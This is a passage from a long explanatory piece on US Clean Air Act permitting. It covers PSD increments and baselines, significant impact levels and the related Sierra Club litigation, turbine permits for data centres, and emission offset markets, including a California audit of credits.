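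Wyoming did this repeatedly in the Powder River Basin, where the Bureau of Land Management leased the coal discussed earlier. EPA made the basin a separate area for particles in 1991. Two large plants had applied for permits there, and in 1992, at Wyoming's request, EPA put the land each one affected into its own area. When a third company applied in 1994, the state asked for the same treatment, and EPA said openly in its notice that the purpose was to avoid starting the count in the rest of the basin. Emissions from coal mines and other small sources there stopped counting against the increment.

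By 2005 at least 20 states had redrawn areas in this way, and Stensvaag found that EPA had not refused a request in more than 20 years. EPA's one firm restriction was that a state could not draw a boundary through the area that a large plant significantly affected.

EPA had a reasonable argument for smaller areas. Many states had listed themselves as a single clean area before anyone knew that the list would determine where baselines applied, and a plant in one corner of Tennessee has little effect on the opposite corner. But a state can divide an area without discarding its baseline date, as North Dakota did in 1990 when it split into two areas and kept the existing dates for both. When critics objected that Nevada was dividing a basin to help mines avoid the limits, EPA replied that states should have a fair degree of freedom to balance air quality with economic planning.

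### Ceilings that nobody calculates

The statute describes the baseline as a concentration in the air, but since 1978 EPA's rules have not required anyone to establish it formally. In 1983 EPA objected when Florida used a method that depended on knowing the baseline, and the agency's 1990 draft manual advised officials that "no determination of the baseline concentration needs to be made". By 2007 EPA had softened its position and said that a state could calculate an actual baseline from an inventory of emissions if it wished. Most places still have no established baseline to add the increment to, so nobody can tell a resident there what the local ceiling is.

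EPA's method can work without knowing the starting concentration. If the model correctly estimates that new sources have added 7, officials know that 2 of the 9 remain, whether the air started at 15 or 12. But the model is hard to check. A resident with a monitor can compare its readings with the national standard of 35, but not with a ceiling that exists only as a formula. The running total of added pollution also becomes harder to maintain over time. To estimate a sulphur dioxide source's emissions in the late 1970s, an engineer may need the fuel records of a plant that has since closed. EPA calls such estimates particularly challenging.

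Monitors detect violations of national air quality standards, but an increment violation usually comes to light only when someone runs a model, often because another company wants to build. Early commentators had expected an area that had used up its increment to be treated much like one that had failed a national standard. The Code of Federal Regulations requires each state to review its plan "on a periodic basis", and within 60 days of learning that an area is violating an increment. The state must then correct the plan within another 60 days unless EPA allows longer. But the regulation sets no interval for the periodic review, so a state that does not check for violations may not learn of one for years.

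Stensvaag concludes that officials have run the increment system to allow as much industrial growth as possible while avoiding baselines, ceilings and monitoring. He proposes bringing the ceilings back. Excluded emissions would still complicate comparisons with monitor readings, but a published ceiling would at least let people ask why the readings were above it.

### Oren and the problem of moving the plant

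Oren's article, *Prevention of Significant Deterioration: Control-Compelling Versus Site-Shifting*, criticised the increment system as a whole. Its title contrasts limits that make a plant control its pollution with limits that only make it move. Plant C's owner fitted better filters because the original design would have exceeded the remaining increment, and EPA argues that increments encourage this. But the owner could instead have built the original design in the next county, where nobody had used any of the increment. The move might protect a park, or it might only spread the same pollution over more clean air. The best available controls are compulsory in either county, so the increment improves technology only when it pushes a company beyond them.

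Oren also described the local ceiling as a third air quality standard that varies from place to place. A county that starts at 10 may rise to 19, while one that starts at 20 may rise to 29. This is a sensible way to limit deterioration in each place, but it makes less sense as health protection, because it allows the same increase in the second county, where the air is already dirtier.

### Sulphur dioxide in North Dakota's national park

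The most prominent dispute over the method concerned Theodore Roosevelt National Park in North Dakota, a Class I area near several large coal-fired power stations. Around 2000, EPA's modelling indicated that sulphur dioxide had risen by more than the increments allowed. State officials disputed the emissions figures and the baseline, and their own modelling showed no violation. The two governments agreed on modelling methods in 2004.

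Both sides could use a sound model and still disagree. Suppose a power station emits 40 tonnes of sulphur dioxide on an average day and 60 on its worst day, and every 10 tonnes adds 1 microgram to the park's 24-hour level. The Class I increment is 5 micrograms. With the average, the station adds 4 and complies, but with the peak it adds 6 and does not. A 24-hour limit exists to control bad days, so the peak is the better figure for current emissions. But the calculation also subtracts emissions on the baseline date, and a high estimate of the peak at that date can make the increase since then look small.

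In 2007, EPA proposed a rule to settle such questions but never made it final. The agency acknowledged that it had never adopted detailed rules for calculating increment use. Its guidance had usually called for using maximum emissions to estimate short-term effects, but states and EPA's regional offices disagreed about how binding that guidance was. A group of western states had asked for more consistency but also wanted some flexibility. Critics objected that the proposal would let states use annual averages and so hide short pollution peaks in the parks.

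### Effect on the air and current tracking

Nobody has a good estimate of how much cleaner the increments have kept the air. A before-and-after comparison would need baselines that officials did not record, and EPA noted in 1974 that most monitors were in polluted places. Stensvaag thought one person probably could not establish how states had applied the whole programme, because the evidence was spread across tens of thousands of documents around the country. The programme's most important effects may also be undocumented, if companies chose a cleaner design or another site before applying for a permit.

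American sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by more than 90 per cent since 1980, largely because of national controls on power stations and fuels. Increments contributed little to the fall, and in many places they probably no longer restrict anyone. Old baselines also become lenient when pollution falls. If an area's annual level was 30 in 1978, its Class II ceiling is 50. If the level has since dropped to 5, new sources could add 45, which would more than undo the improvement. The increment would allow this, though the national standards and the required controls would probably stop new sources before they reached the ceiling.

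Every state must ensure that new plants stay within the increments, and Nevada is one that still keeps a running account of their use. According to the Nevada Division of Environmental Protection's *Increment Tracking*, the state models the baseline and current concentrations at each point and calculates the difference. This gives people an estimated baseline to inspect, whereas EPA's usual method does not require one. Nevada has more than 250 planning areas, based on its water basins, so a single application may set the baseline date in several of them while others still have none. The state's public guide lists increments for PM10, nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide but not for PM2.5, although EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) for Particulate Matter Less Than 2.5 Micrometers* (2010) applied PM2.5 increments from October 2011.

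## Significant impact levels: contributions treated as too small to count

Plant D could not get a permit in the county where three plants had used up the whole increment, but only because it would add enough pollution to count. The Clean Air Act requires the owner of a large new plant to show that its emissions "will not cause, or contribute to" pollution above a national standard or an increment. If the air was already over the limit, a literal reading of those words would bar even a plant that added almost nothing. EPA has long let officials read them less strictly by using significant impact levels (SILs), concentrations below which a new plant's effect is treated as too small to count.

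The significant impact level for PM2.5 over 24 hours is 1.2 micrograms per cubic metre. If Plant D would add 1.1, officials may issue the permit even though the county's level would rise from 24 to 25.1, above its ceiling of 24. Plant E can then get a permit to add another 1.1 on the same basis.

### The two-stage test

Under EPA's *Guidance on Significant Impact Levels for Ozone and Fine Particles* (2018), engineers first model the new plant by itself. If its highest predicted effect anywhere is below the significant impact level (SIL), officials can generally conclude that the plant passes. The applicant then skips the cumulative analysis, which would add the plant's pollution to the existing background and to emissions from other nearby sources.

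If the plant's effect reaches the SIL, the applicant must do the cumulative analysis. If that analysis predicts a breach, officials may use the SIL a second time, in what EPA calls a "culpability analysis". They look at how much the new plant adds at the place and time of the breach. If the amount is below the SIL, they can find the plant "not culpable" and issue the permit. Otherwise the owner must reduce the plant's effect there or secure cuts from other sources.

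Only the first use saves work, because it avoids a cumulative analysis, which requires an inventory of everyone else's emissions and a lot of modelling. By the time of the second use, the applicant has done that analysis and officials know that the total is too high.

EPA published its first significant impact levels in 1978 and based them on the increments for national parks and wilderness areas (Class I areas). The 24-hour level for sulphur dioxide is 5 micrograms, the same as the entire Class I increment. A contribution therefore must be counted against the national standard only if it is large enough to use up a park's entire allowance.

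### What Alabama Power allows an agency to ignore

EPA originally based its legal justification for significant impact levels on Alabama Power v. Costle (1979). The D.C. Circuit held that, unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid", an agency can usually make exceptions for de minimis matters when "the burdens of regulation yield a gain of trivial or no value". But if a rule does produce benefits of the kind Congress wanted, the agency cannot use this power to waive it on the grounds that the benefits cost too much.

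Whether a SIL is justified therefore depends on whether the analysis it skips would have been useful. The analysis could hardly change the decision if a plant would add 0.01 micrograms to air that is 20 below the standard, but it would reveal a breach if the plant would add 1.1 to air that is 0.5 below. At the first stage, engineers calculate only the plant's own effect, which is not enough to tell these cases apart.

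### Sierra Club v. EPA (2013)

In 2010 EPA added SILs for PM2.5 to its permit regulations, set at 1.2 micrograms per cubic meter averaged over 24 hours and 0.3 averaged over a year. It derived them by scaling down the older PM10 values in proportion to the two pollutants' national standards. Under the federal version of the rule, a plant whose contribution was below the SIL automatically passed. States could adopt a similar provision.

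The Sierra Club challenged the rule. In *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Chief Judge Sentelle (2013) described the group's main example. Suppose the air already averages 35 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic meter over 24 hours, exactly the national standard. A new plant would add 1 microgram, which is below the SIL of 1.2. The plant could push the area over the standard and still pass. The Sierra Club also pointed out that an unlimited number of such plants could together breach the standard, and that a plant in a clean area could worsen the air in a dirty area downwind.

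EPA conceded that the rule was flawed. In the explanation published with the rule, it had told officials to decide for themselves when even a de minimis effect would contribute to a problem, but the rule itself gave them no power to ask for a cumulative analysis once a plant was below the SIL. EPA asked the court to strike down those provisions, and the court did.

The Sierra Club wanted a ruling on whether EPA could use SILs at all. The judges declined, because EPA might abandon SILs or write better ones. But they rejected an argument from an industry group, the Utility Air Regulatory Group, that the rule was harmless because states must revise their plans when a breach occurs. They said the Act requires proof before construction, so fixing breaches later is not enough.

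The court did strike down a related exemption. The Act requires a year of air monitoring before an owner applies for a permit, and EPA had excused plants with small predicted effects. The judges found that Congress had been "extraordinarily rigid" on this point. They reasoned that when a breach is imminent, a plant may cause it even if its effect is too small to measure accurately.

As a stopgap, EPA advised officials in 2014 to use the PM2.5 SILs only where the gap between the existing level and the standard was larger than the SIL. In the valley with a limit of 100 and a threshold of 2, the fifth factory would still have passed, because the level before it was 97.6. The sixth would have faced a full review, because only 0.5 units were left. This check would have kept the valley under its limit, provided the figure for existing pollution included the earlier factories. That figure can lag,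 since monitors cannot measure pollution from a plant that has a permit but has not yet opened.

### SILs based on variation in monitor readings

EPA dropped that check in 2018, when it replaced the old method of setting SILs. It considered the check unnecessary because it intended the new values to work even where existing pollution had already used up much of what a standard allowed.

The new method is based on the fact that air quality varies with the weather and factory activity. For each monitor in the national network, EPA took the figure that officials compare with the standard, such as a three-year average. It then used a statistical technique called the bootstrap, which draws many new sets of readings at random from the real ones and recalculates the figure for each set. The spread of the results shows how much the figure could vary by chance.

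EPA next had to decide how much of that spread to treat as insignificant. It used a 50 per cent confidence interval, which contains the middle half of the results. EPA measured the interval at each site as a percentage of the site's own figure, took the median of these percentages across the country, and multiplied it by the national standard.

| Standard | 2018 SIL | 2024 SIL | 2024 SIL as a share of the standard |
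|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 8 hours: 70 parts per billion | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4% |
| PM2.5, 24 hours: 35 micrograms | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.4% |
| PM2.5, annual: 12 micrograms, then 9 from 2024 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 1.4% |

EPA chose the 50 per cent interval partly for practical reasons, as the statistics did not require it. It also calculated intervals of 25, 68, 75 and 95 per cent. It ruled out 68 per cent and above because 68 per cent corresponds to a change of one standard deviation, which could count as statistically significant. It chose 50 per cent over 25 because very small SILs would be of little use to officials. If the variation follows a bell curve, a 25 per cent interval would have made the SILs roughly half as large.

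After EPA tightened the annual PM2.5 standard from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter, *Supplement to the Guidance on Significant Impact Levels* (Wayland and Mathias, 2024) updated the agency's significant impact levels (SILs) using readings from 2020 to 2022. A plant that would add 0.15 micrograms per cubic meter to the annual average was below the old SIL but is above the new one.

EPA's calculation of the 24-hour value gave 1.5 micrograms in 2018 and 1.6 in 2024, but EPA kept 1.2 both times. Under a separate regulation, which the court left in place in 2013, a plant that adds more than 1.2 to air that breaches the standard contributes to the breach. An effect of 1.4 is therefore insignificant under EPA's statistics but counts as a contribution under its regulation. In 2018 EPA committed to begin reconsidering the regulation within 18 months, but the regulation still contained the 1.2 figure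 in 2024.

### Reading "contribute" as "contribute meaningfully"

EPA also changed its legal argument. Its *Application of Significant Impact Levels in the Air Quality Demonstration* (2018) argues that a plant with a tiny effect does not "contribute" to a breach, so the agency no longer needs the power to make exceptions that the court described in *Alabama Power*. On this reading, a plant below the SIL has met the requirement and needs no exemption. EPA therefore has to show only that the effect is not "meaningful or significant", rather than that the skipped analysis would be worthless.

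The lawyers argued that "contribute" was open to interpretation, because Congress did not define it and the D.C. Circuit found it ambiguous in another part of the Act in 2009. They also noted that the permit programme is meant to allow growth as well as prevent "significant" deterioration. Computer models can predict extremely small increases, so they argued that a literal reading would block a plant over an increase with no practical importance. Finally, in areas that already fail a standard, Congress required every large new source to offset its emissions, regardless of its effect on the air. In cleaner areas it required an analysis of each plant's effect, which the lawyers said suggests that it expected officials to use judgement.

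Sommers and Johnson (2019) pointed out in *Final Opening Brief of Petitioner Sierra Club* that Congress wrote "significantly contribute" elsewhere in the Act but not here. The D.C. Circuit had also held in 2004 that "contribute", in a provision on vehicle engines, does not require significance. They added that the standards and increments already define significant deterioration, so a SIL adds a second test of significance that Congress did not ask for.

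EPA is right that the law needs some lower limit, because otherwise a plant could be blamed for a modelled billionth of a microgram hundreds of miles away. But that justifies only a very small limit, and 1.2 micrograms is more than 3 per cent of the standard. EPA's reading also fits "contribute" better than "cause". By the lawyers' own definition, a plant causes a breach if the breach would not have happened without it, which seems to be true of a plant that raises the level from 34.5 to 35.6. EPA's argument has been weaker still since 2024, when the Supreme Court in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo told judges to stop deferring to agencies merely because a statute is ambiguous.

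### Why noise does not cancel an addition

EPA argued on statistical grounds that a plant contributing less than the SIL cannot "cause" a breach, because a change that small could appear at a monitor even if nobody built the plant.

This confuses what a monitor can detect with what is in the air. If an official has only two readings that differ by 1 microgram, the difference may well be due to chance. But an official reviewing a permit has a model of the plant and knows roughly how much it will emit. Weather raises readings in some years and lowers them in others, but the plant adds pollution whatever the weather.

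As a rough calculation, suppose an area's underlying 24-hour level is 33.8, and its official three-year figure varies around that by the amount EPA found in 2024. If the variation follows a bell curve, the figure has about a 31 per cent chance of exceeding 35. A plant that contributes just under 1.2 on the days that matter raises the chance to about 50 per cent, and a second such plant raises it to about 69 per cent. Together the two plants more than double the risk of a breach, though nobody could prove from the readings that either was responsible.

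Plants that are each below the SIL can also exceed an increment together. Eight plants that each add 1.15 micrograms at the same spot add 9.2 in total, which is more than the whole Class II increment of 9. Sommers and Johnson gave a similar example for ozone, in which two plants each add 0.9 parts per billion where the level is already 70. They compared EPA's approach to saying that water poured into a bucket will not make it overflow, without checking how full the bucket is or who else is pouring.

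The National Park Service had objected to a draft of the guidance in 2016, writing that it was "untenable" to call such an effect insignificant where the air was already at or near the standard. EPA itself had accepted in 2010 that several de minimis effects could together cause air quality problems, and that SILs might leave those problems unaddressed because no single source was significant.

EPA replies that the permit programme is only one part of a state's plan. It controls new and expanded plants, while other parts of the plan deal with pollution from existing ones. Where existing factories have brought pollution almost to the limit, EPA argues, the state should make them cut emissions instead of refusing a new plant that would add very little. This argument is somewhat fair, as it is for the Canadian power station that would be one of many threats to a river's fish.

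But the reply assumes that the state will act, and the court had already rejected a version of it in 2013. It also fits badly when the pollution comes from a series of recent plants that each passed below the SIL, because each plant becomes an existing source the day it opens and is then left to some other part of the plan. Sommers and Johnson add that EPA almost never moves a county from attainment to nonattainment when its air gets worse, so the stricter duties that come with nonattainment may not apply.

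SILs would do much less harm if someone kept a running total of these small contributions. EPA accepts that even de minimis effects use up increment, so a later applicant's cumulative analysis should include Plants D and E. If that applicant's own effect is above the SIL, it may be refused a permit as a result. But if every applicant's effect is below the SIL, nobody has to do the analysis.

### The 2020 ruling and the missing rule

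The Sierra Club challenged the 2018 guidance too, but the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case. Judge Wilkins (2020), in *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency*, explained that courts can review only an agency's final actions, which have direct legal consequences. The guidance had no such consequences, because officials could use EPA's values, develop their own or ignore SILs. Officials who used a SIL had to justify it in each permit's record. The court gave no opinion on whether SILs are lawful.

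In practice, officials may have less freedom than that suggests. Ohio's environmental agency had warned EPA that people would treat the guidance as binding. A small state office has little reason to develop its own statistics when EPA supplies a number and a legal and technical case for it. Opponents must now wait for a permit that relies on a SIL and challenge that permit. In a separate opinion, Wilkins argued that any such challenge to the guidance itself belongs in the D.C. Circuit. Judge Randolph, another member of the panel, saw no reason to decide that question in advance.

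EPA had described the guidance as the first of two steps. The agency would learn from officials' experience and then, if appropriate, write a binding rule, which opponents could have challenged directly. EPA's *Significant Impact Levels (SILs) & Cumulative Analyses*, an index of its documents on the subject last updated in March 2026, lists nothing newer than the 2024 supplement.

### Tons per year

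Most sources of pollution are never tested against a SIL because they emit less than the permit programme's threshold of 100 or 250 tons a year. Expansions of large plants have lower thresholds, including 40 tons a year for nitrogen oxides and 10 for directly emitted PM2.5. These thresholds are easier to apply than a SIL because an engineer can estimate tons without modelling air quality, but for the same reason they are a cruder guide to harm. They make no distinction between 200 tons from a tall chimney on an empty plain and 200 tons from a short one beside a school.

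Some threshold of this kind is unavoidable, because no agency could review every bakery and boiler. But it gives developers a strong reason to stay just below it. Stensvaag's 2008 article on when new plants need these permits explains that getting one can delay construction by two years or more. The process also requires pollution controls and a public hearing that can lead to appeals and lawsuits.

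One company avoided all this by giving false figures. In the 1980s Louisiana-Pacific built 11 factories in eight states to make waferboard, a substitute for plywood. State officials said it deliberately underestimated their emissions, often by thousands of tons a year. In Georgia, inspectors found a plant emitting 1,500 tons of volatile organic chemicals a year, more than six times what the company had predicted. A competitor, International Paper, had described the pollution from a similar Georgia plant accurately and opened a year later. Louisiana-Pacific paid a penalty of $11.1 million in 1993, then the largest civil fine under the Clean Air Act, but by then it had 43 per cent of a $1.2 billion market.

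An owner can legally stay below the threshold by accepting a limit on the plant. The threshold applies to a plant's "potential to emit", which EPA at first calculated as if the plant had no filters. Alabama Power required the agency to take the filters into account. An owner whose plant could emit 400 tons can therefore agree to better filters or shorter hours, reduce its potential to emit to 240 tons, and avoid the federal permit. As with a mitigated finding under NEPA, the exemption depends on somebody enforcing the limit. EPA insisted for years that only federally enforceable limits counted, until the D.C. Circuit rejected that position.

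Splitting a project is another way to stay below a threshold. EPA generally counts neighbouring facilities as one source if they are in the same industrial group and under common control, so an owner can't avoid review just by dividing a factory on paper. This rule doesn't cover two unrelated companies on adjoining land, or one company that expands by 39 tons and makes a separate expansion some years later. The D.C. Circuit noted the general problem in a different Clean Air Act case in 2000, writing that "significant contribution may disappear if emissions activity is sliced too thinly".

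### Gas turbines at data centres

Data centres have made these boundaries more important. Developers often want electricity sooner than the grid can supply it, so some install gas turbines on site. Suppose each turbine could emit 30 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Eight turbines would stay below the 250-ton threshold, where it applies, and a ninth would bring the total to 270. Whether the site crosses the threshold can therefore depend on which turbines officials have to count.

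In December 2025 EPA (2025) opened a web page of permit guidance for data centres, as part of an effort to speed up construction of the centres and their backup generators. According to the law firm Clark Hill's *EPA's New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026), a rule that followed in January created a category of "temporary" turbines, which operate for less than 24 months and burn up to 850 million British thermal units of fuel an hour, roughly enough to generate 80 or 90 megawatts each. An owner may not replace one temporary turbine with another to avoid a permit. The rule also exempts some "low use" turbines from needing a federal operating permit, although Clark Hill doubts that such turbines could meet a data centre's needs.

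EPA has also suggested that it could regulate some portable turbines as "nonroad engines", a class of mobile source, though this would take a further rule. Those turbines would then no longer count towards the 250-ton threshold for a construction permit. A site could run any number of them without reaching the threshold, although people living nearby would breathe the same exhaust.

A court may have to settle part of this first. In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP and others sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and a related firm in federal court in Mississippi. According to Clark Hill, the data centre's operator had relied on the turbines' "temporary" status to run them without a permit or emission controls. The Justice Department has indicated that it may intervene or file a brief in support of the government's policy of "global AI dominance".

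## Emission offsets in areas that already exceed the standard

A significant impact level lets a large plant in a clean area add a little pollution without being held responsible for it. The Clean Air Act makes no such allowance in a nonattainment area, where every large new or expanded plant must use the strictest controls and secure emission cuts elsewhere at least equal to its own emissions. EPA drew this contrast in its 2018 legal memorandum. It wrote that in nonattainment areas the Act "in effect conclusively presumes" that the plant contributes to the problem, which leaves officials no discretion to excuse it.

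EPA devised offsets in 1976 because a literal reading of the 1970 Act would have stopped large new plants in many cities. Congress wrote them into law the next year.

The presumption makes sense where pollution already exceeds the limit, because no allowable increase is left to divide among new sources. But it depends on EPA's designation of the area. A plant that adds 1.1 micrograms per cubic meter of fine particles where the level is 34.5 may need no offset, while the same plant in an area that EPA lists as failing the standard must offset all its emissions.

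### What the owner has to do

The controls must achieve the "lowest achievable emission rate". This is either the tightest limit that any state's plan sets for that kind of plant, unless the owner shows it is unachievable, or the lowest rate that any such plant has achieved in practice, whichever is stricter. In clean areas, plants need only the best available controls, with some allowance for cost.

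Under the U.S. Code, the owner's other large plants in the state must also comply with the Clean Air Act or be on a schedule to do so. The owner must compare alternative sites and designs and show that the plant's benefits significantly outweigh its environmental and social costs. The offsetting cuts must normally come from the same nonattainment area and take effect by the time the plant opens.

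For ozone, which forms in sunlight from nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds, the required offset rises with the severity of the problem. EPA's *Required SIP Elements by Nonattainment Classification* gives the ratios and the emissions at which a plant counts as large. "Marginal" means only slightly over the standard. The last column applies each ratio to a plant that emits 100 tons a year.

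| Class of area | Years allowed to meet the standard | Plant counts as large from | Offset ratio | Cuts needed for 100 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 3 | 100 tons a year | 1.1 to 1 | 110 tons |
| Moderate | 6 | 100 tons a year | 1.15 to 1 | 115 tons |
| Serious | 9 | 50 tons a year | 1.2 to 1 | 120 tons |
| Severe | 15 or 17 | 25 tons a year | 1.3 to 1 | 130 tons |
| Extreme | 20 | 10 tons a year | 1.5 to 1 | 150 tons |

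Suppose a factory in a severe area would emit 500 tons of nitrogen oxides a year without controls. The strictest controls bring that down to 100 tons, and the owner then pays a refinery to cut its emissions by 130 tons. After the factory opens, the area's yearly emissions are 30 tons lower than before.

In the valley with a limit of 100 units, the sixth factory took the level to 101.4. If a seventh adds 1.9 units and must offset them at a ratio of 1.3 to 1, its owner has to secure cuts of 2.47 units, and the level falls to 100.83. After two more factories on the same terms, it is 99.69, back under the limit. Under this rule, each new factory lowers the total, provided the cuts are real.

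The ratio leaves some margin for promised cuts that do not happen. At 1.3 to 1, emissions in the area do not rise overall if at least 77 per cent of the promised cuts happen. The required share is 91 per cent in an area classified as marginal and 67 per cent in one classified as extreme.

Plants below the threshold need no federal offset. But the Act requires officials to count small new sources when they calculate whether an area's total emissions are falling, so in principle the state has to make up for their emissions with cuts elsewhere.

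### Which cuts count

EPA sets out the tests for a valid offset in a 2026 proposal in the Federal Register (2026). The cut must be:

- real, meaning that it reduces what a source actually emits, so a factory with a permit for 50 tons that emits 20 can earn credit for at most 20 by closing
- surplus, meaning that the law does not already require it and the state has not relied on it in another air quality programme
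- quantifiable, so that someone else can repeat the calculation and get the same answer
- permanent, lasting as long as the plant that relies on it
- federally enforceable, so that EPA can act if the old source starts polluting again

An inspector can check most of these from records and site visits. The surplus test is harder to check because it needs a baseline, which is what the old source would be emitting today if nobody had claimed credit for cutting its emissions.

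### Credit banks and prices

A company that closes a boiler or fits better filters than the law requires can apply for an emission reduction credit. If the regulator approves, the company can keep the credit in a "bank" (a register of unused credits) or sell all or part of it to someone who wants to build. Some buyers use brokers, partly because a public purchase would reveal their plans to competitors.

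The economists Shapiro and Walker (2025) studied these markets in *Is Air Pollution Regulation Too Lenient?*, using transaction records from California and Texas and a broker's data for 14 other states and Washington, DC. They counted 226 markets in the 2010s, covering areas with about half the US population. Offset prices rose 5 to 8 per cent a year after inflation, and were about 5.6 times as high in extreme ozone areas as in marginal ones.

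Local supply explains much of the difference. Los Angeles has failed to meet the standards since the 1970s, and new plants have used up most of the cheap emission cuts there. In Houston, credits for volatile organic compounds cost less than $1,000 a ton until 2010. Then cheap natural gas led to a wave of petrochemical building, and the price passed $10,000. These prices are yearly equivalents, and a permanent credit costs more.

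Credit prices give companies a reason to pollute less than the rules allow. If credits sell for $4,000 a ton and a better filter would cut pollution for $3,000 a ton, the owner profits by buying the filter. Shapiro and Walker therefore treat the price as the cost of cutting one more ton, and compare it with the health and other benefits. For nitrogen oxides, the average benefit was $42,000 to $50,000 a ton, against average prices of $1,100 to $4,300. Of the forty markets they list separately, only Houston's market for volatile organic compounds had benefits below the price.

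Shapiro and Walker conclude that regulation is too lenient almost everywhere, and this holds under large changes in their assumptions. For nitrogen oxides, the benefit of cutting emissions would equal the price of offset credits only if the value placed on preventing a death fell from $8.8 million to about $0.5 million. However, the price reflects the cost of real cuts only if the credits represent real cuts. Shapiro and Walker write that doubts on this point "have not been prominent" in these markets, where states and EPA enforce the rules tightly, but a state audit in California gives more reason for doubt.

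### The San Joaquin Valley audit

The San Joaquin Valley, a farming and oil region in central California, is an extreme ozone area. Environmental groups asked the state to examine the valley's emission reduction credits, and the California Air Resources Board published the results in its *Review of the San Joaquin Valley Emission Reduction Credit System* (2020).

One problem was the age of the credits. Suppose a company shut down a boiler in 1990 and banked a credit for 10 tons a year, and that in 1999 the local air district ordered such boilers to cut emissions by 80 per cent. Had the boiler kept running, it would have emitted only 2 tons a year after the cut. If a new plant uses the credit in 2020 to offset 10 tons a year, the shutdown by then saves only 2 tons a year, so the other 8 are not offset.

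Federal rules set a credit's value on the day a company uses it, so this one would be worth 2 tons. The district valued it at the original 10. EPA had allowed this since 2001, as long as the district found other cuts to cover the difference, and every year the district reported that it had. The state had once sided with the district. The California Air Resources Board's *San Joaquin Valley ERC Program Review Public Documents* lists a 1993 letter in which the board opposed the federal method.

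The auditors questioned two kinds of emission cut counted in the yearly reports. Farmers had replaced diesel irrigation pumps with electric ones, and the district calculated the savings as if the old engines had always run at full power. The auditors put the overstatement at 35 per cent or more. Six of the ten projects they checked were also in the records of a state subsidy programme, which restricts use of the resulting cuts.

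The district had also counted closures for which no owner had claimed credit. In 2011 it counted 528.8 tons a year for six petroleum tanks that had been idle since 2001. A 2009 permit had limited the whole facility to 50 tons.

The auditors then checked 52 of the projects behind the banked credits, and half lacked enough supporting documents. But a check of 30 recent construction permits suggested that the district was applying its own rules consistently, so the faults were mostly in the rules and the accounting.

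The district responded quickly. Sheikh (2020), the district's director, recommended withdrawing both kinds of cut from the accounts in *Update on District Response to California Air Resources Board's Review*, but acknowledged that without them the district could no longer show that its system matched the federal one for nitrogen oxides or volatile organic compounds. In *Update on District Emission Reduction Credit System*, Sheikh (2022) proposed full federal offsets for nitrogen oxides, as already applied to volatile organic compounds. Three clean-air advocates later resigned from the district's advisory group on credits, according to Capital & Main's *Clean Air Reps Quit Advisory Group*.

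The South Coast district, which covers Los Angeles, had a related dispute over its reserve accounts. These supply offsets to essential services, such as hospitals and sewage works, and to some smaller businesses. Some of the offsets come from facilities that closed without their owners claiming credits. In 2007 the district tried to open the reserve to new power stations. Environmental groups sued, and a state court blocked the plan in 2008 because the district had not properly studied its environmental effects. The ruling also held up permits for many ordinary users of the reserve until the state legislature intervened in 2009.

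Regulators had accepted emission cuts without checking them well enough, as they had with mitigation promises under NEPA. But offsets at least left accounts that an auditor could check line by line.

### How much offsets have done for the air

The San Joaquin Valley Air Pollution Control District's *2024-2025 Annual Offset Equivalency Report* (2025) reports that the valley's nitrogen oxide emissions have fallen over several decades by more than 75 per cent from vehicles and industry combined, and by more than 94 per cent from the fixed sources the district regulates. The district also points out that companies cannot buy credits instead of controlling pollution, because a new plant must first install the best available controls and pass a health review.

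Offsets can explain only a small part of that fall, because most of each offset cancels the new plant's own emissions and only the excess cleans the air. If new plants in an extreme area emit 200 tons a year, a perfect offset system removes 300 tons, for a net reduction of 100. The district credits the fall to its more than 670 rules and to $7.5 billion of investment in clean-air projects. Offsets probably did more by keeping new plants from reversing some of those gains and by making dirty plants expensive to build, but neither the district nor Shapiro and Walker measured this.

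Offsets also did not stop industry from growing in Houston, where companies added refining capacity while credit prices rose more than tenfold. In the San Joaquin Valley, the district gave no final approval in the year to August 2025 to any new plant or expansion that would add large emissions of particles or sulphur oxides. Scarce credits may have deterred companies, or they may have had no such plans.

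When a district tightens the limits on existing plants, credits also become scarcer, because fewer of the plants' possible emission cuts count as surplus and old credits lose value under the federal method.

### Proposals to relax or replace offsets

A shortage of credits is a common argument for changing offset rules. Parts of Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, are a moderate ozone nonattainment area, and the county says it does not appear to have enough credits for expected growth. In April 2026 EPA proposed to approve a county rule that would let fleet owners earn credits by replacing or refitting their vehicles and sell those credits to factories and power stations.

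This is the most defensible of the recent proposals because it would increase the supply of credits without lowering the offset ratio. But a firm that was going to replace its lorries in three years anyway could sell credits for a cut that lasts only three years. EPA concluded that the rule's monitoring and reporting requirements would ensure valid credits. The Valley's experience with irrigation pumps, which also involved switching away from old diesel engines, suggests that someone outside the county should check the calculations.

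Bills in Congress would go further. A House subcommittee approved seven changes to the Clean Air Act on party lines in December 2025 (Reilly, 2025, *House panel approves major changes to the Clean Air Act*). One of them, the *Air Permitting Improvements to Protect National Security Act of 2025* (2026), would let the President waive offsets for semiconductor and critical mineral plants on national security grounds. The full House had not yet voted on it in late August 2026.

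Supporters of the bills argue that needless regulation raises costs and delays projects the country needs. Earthjustice replies that offsets keep air quality improving as large plants arrive. In a moderate area, a 100-ton plant with a full waiver would raise emissions by 100 tons instead of lowering them by 15.

The Act already has a narrower remedy for scarce offsets. Since 1990 it has let certain rocket-engine test sites pay a fee if they have used every available offset and a federal agency certifies that the testing is essential to national security. The state must spend the money on cutting emissions in the same area. The new bill would also let states accept other methods or fees, but the presidential waiver could remove the offset duty altogether. The case for the waiver is weak if a fee would solve the same problem.

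Another bill would change which areas need offsets by leaving out foreign pollution when EPA judges whether an area meets the standard. The House passed it by 220 votes to 208 on 16 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bill Excluding Foreign Emissions in Air Evaluations Passes House* (2026). Its sponsor says businesses should not pay for pollution they cannot control, which is a fair complaint. But an area could then pass while its residents breathed air above the limit, and large new plants there would no longer have to secure offsets.

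EPA also wants to speed up construction, partly to help AI data centres. Its *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026) would let companies build the parts of a plant that do not emit pollution, such as concrete pads and some buildings, before they have a permit. EPA says public health would be as protected as it is now, because the permit requirements, including offsets, would remain.

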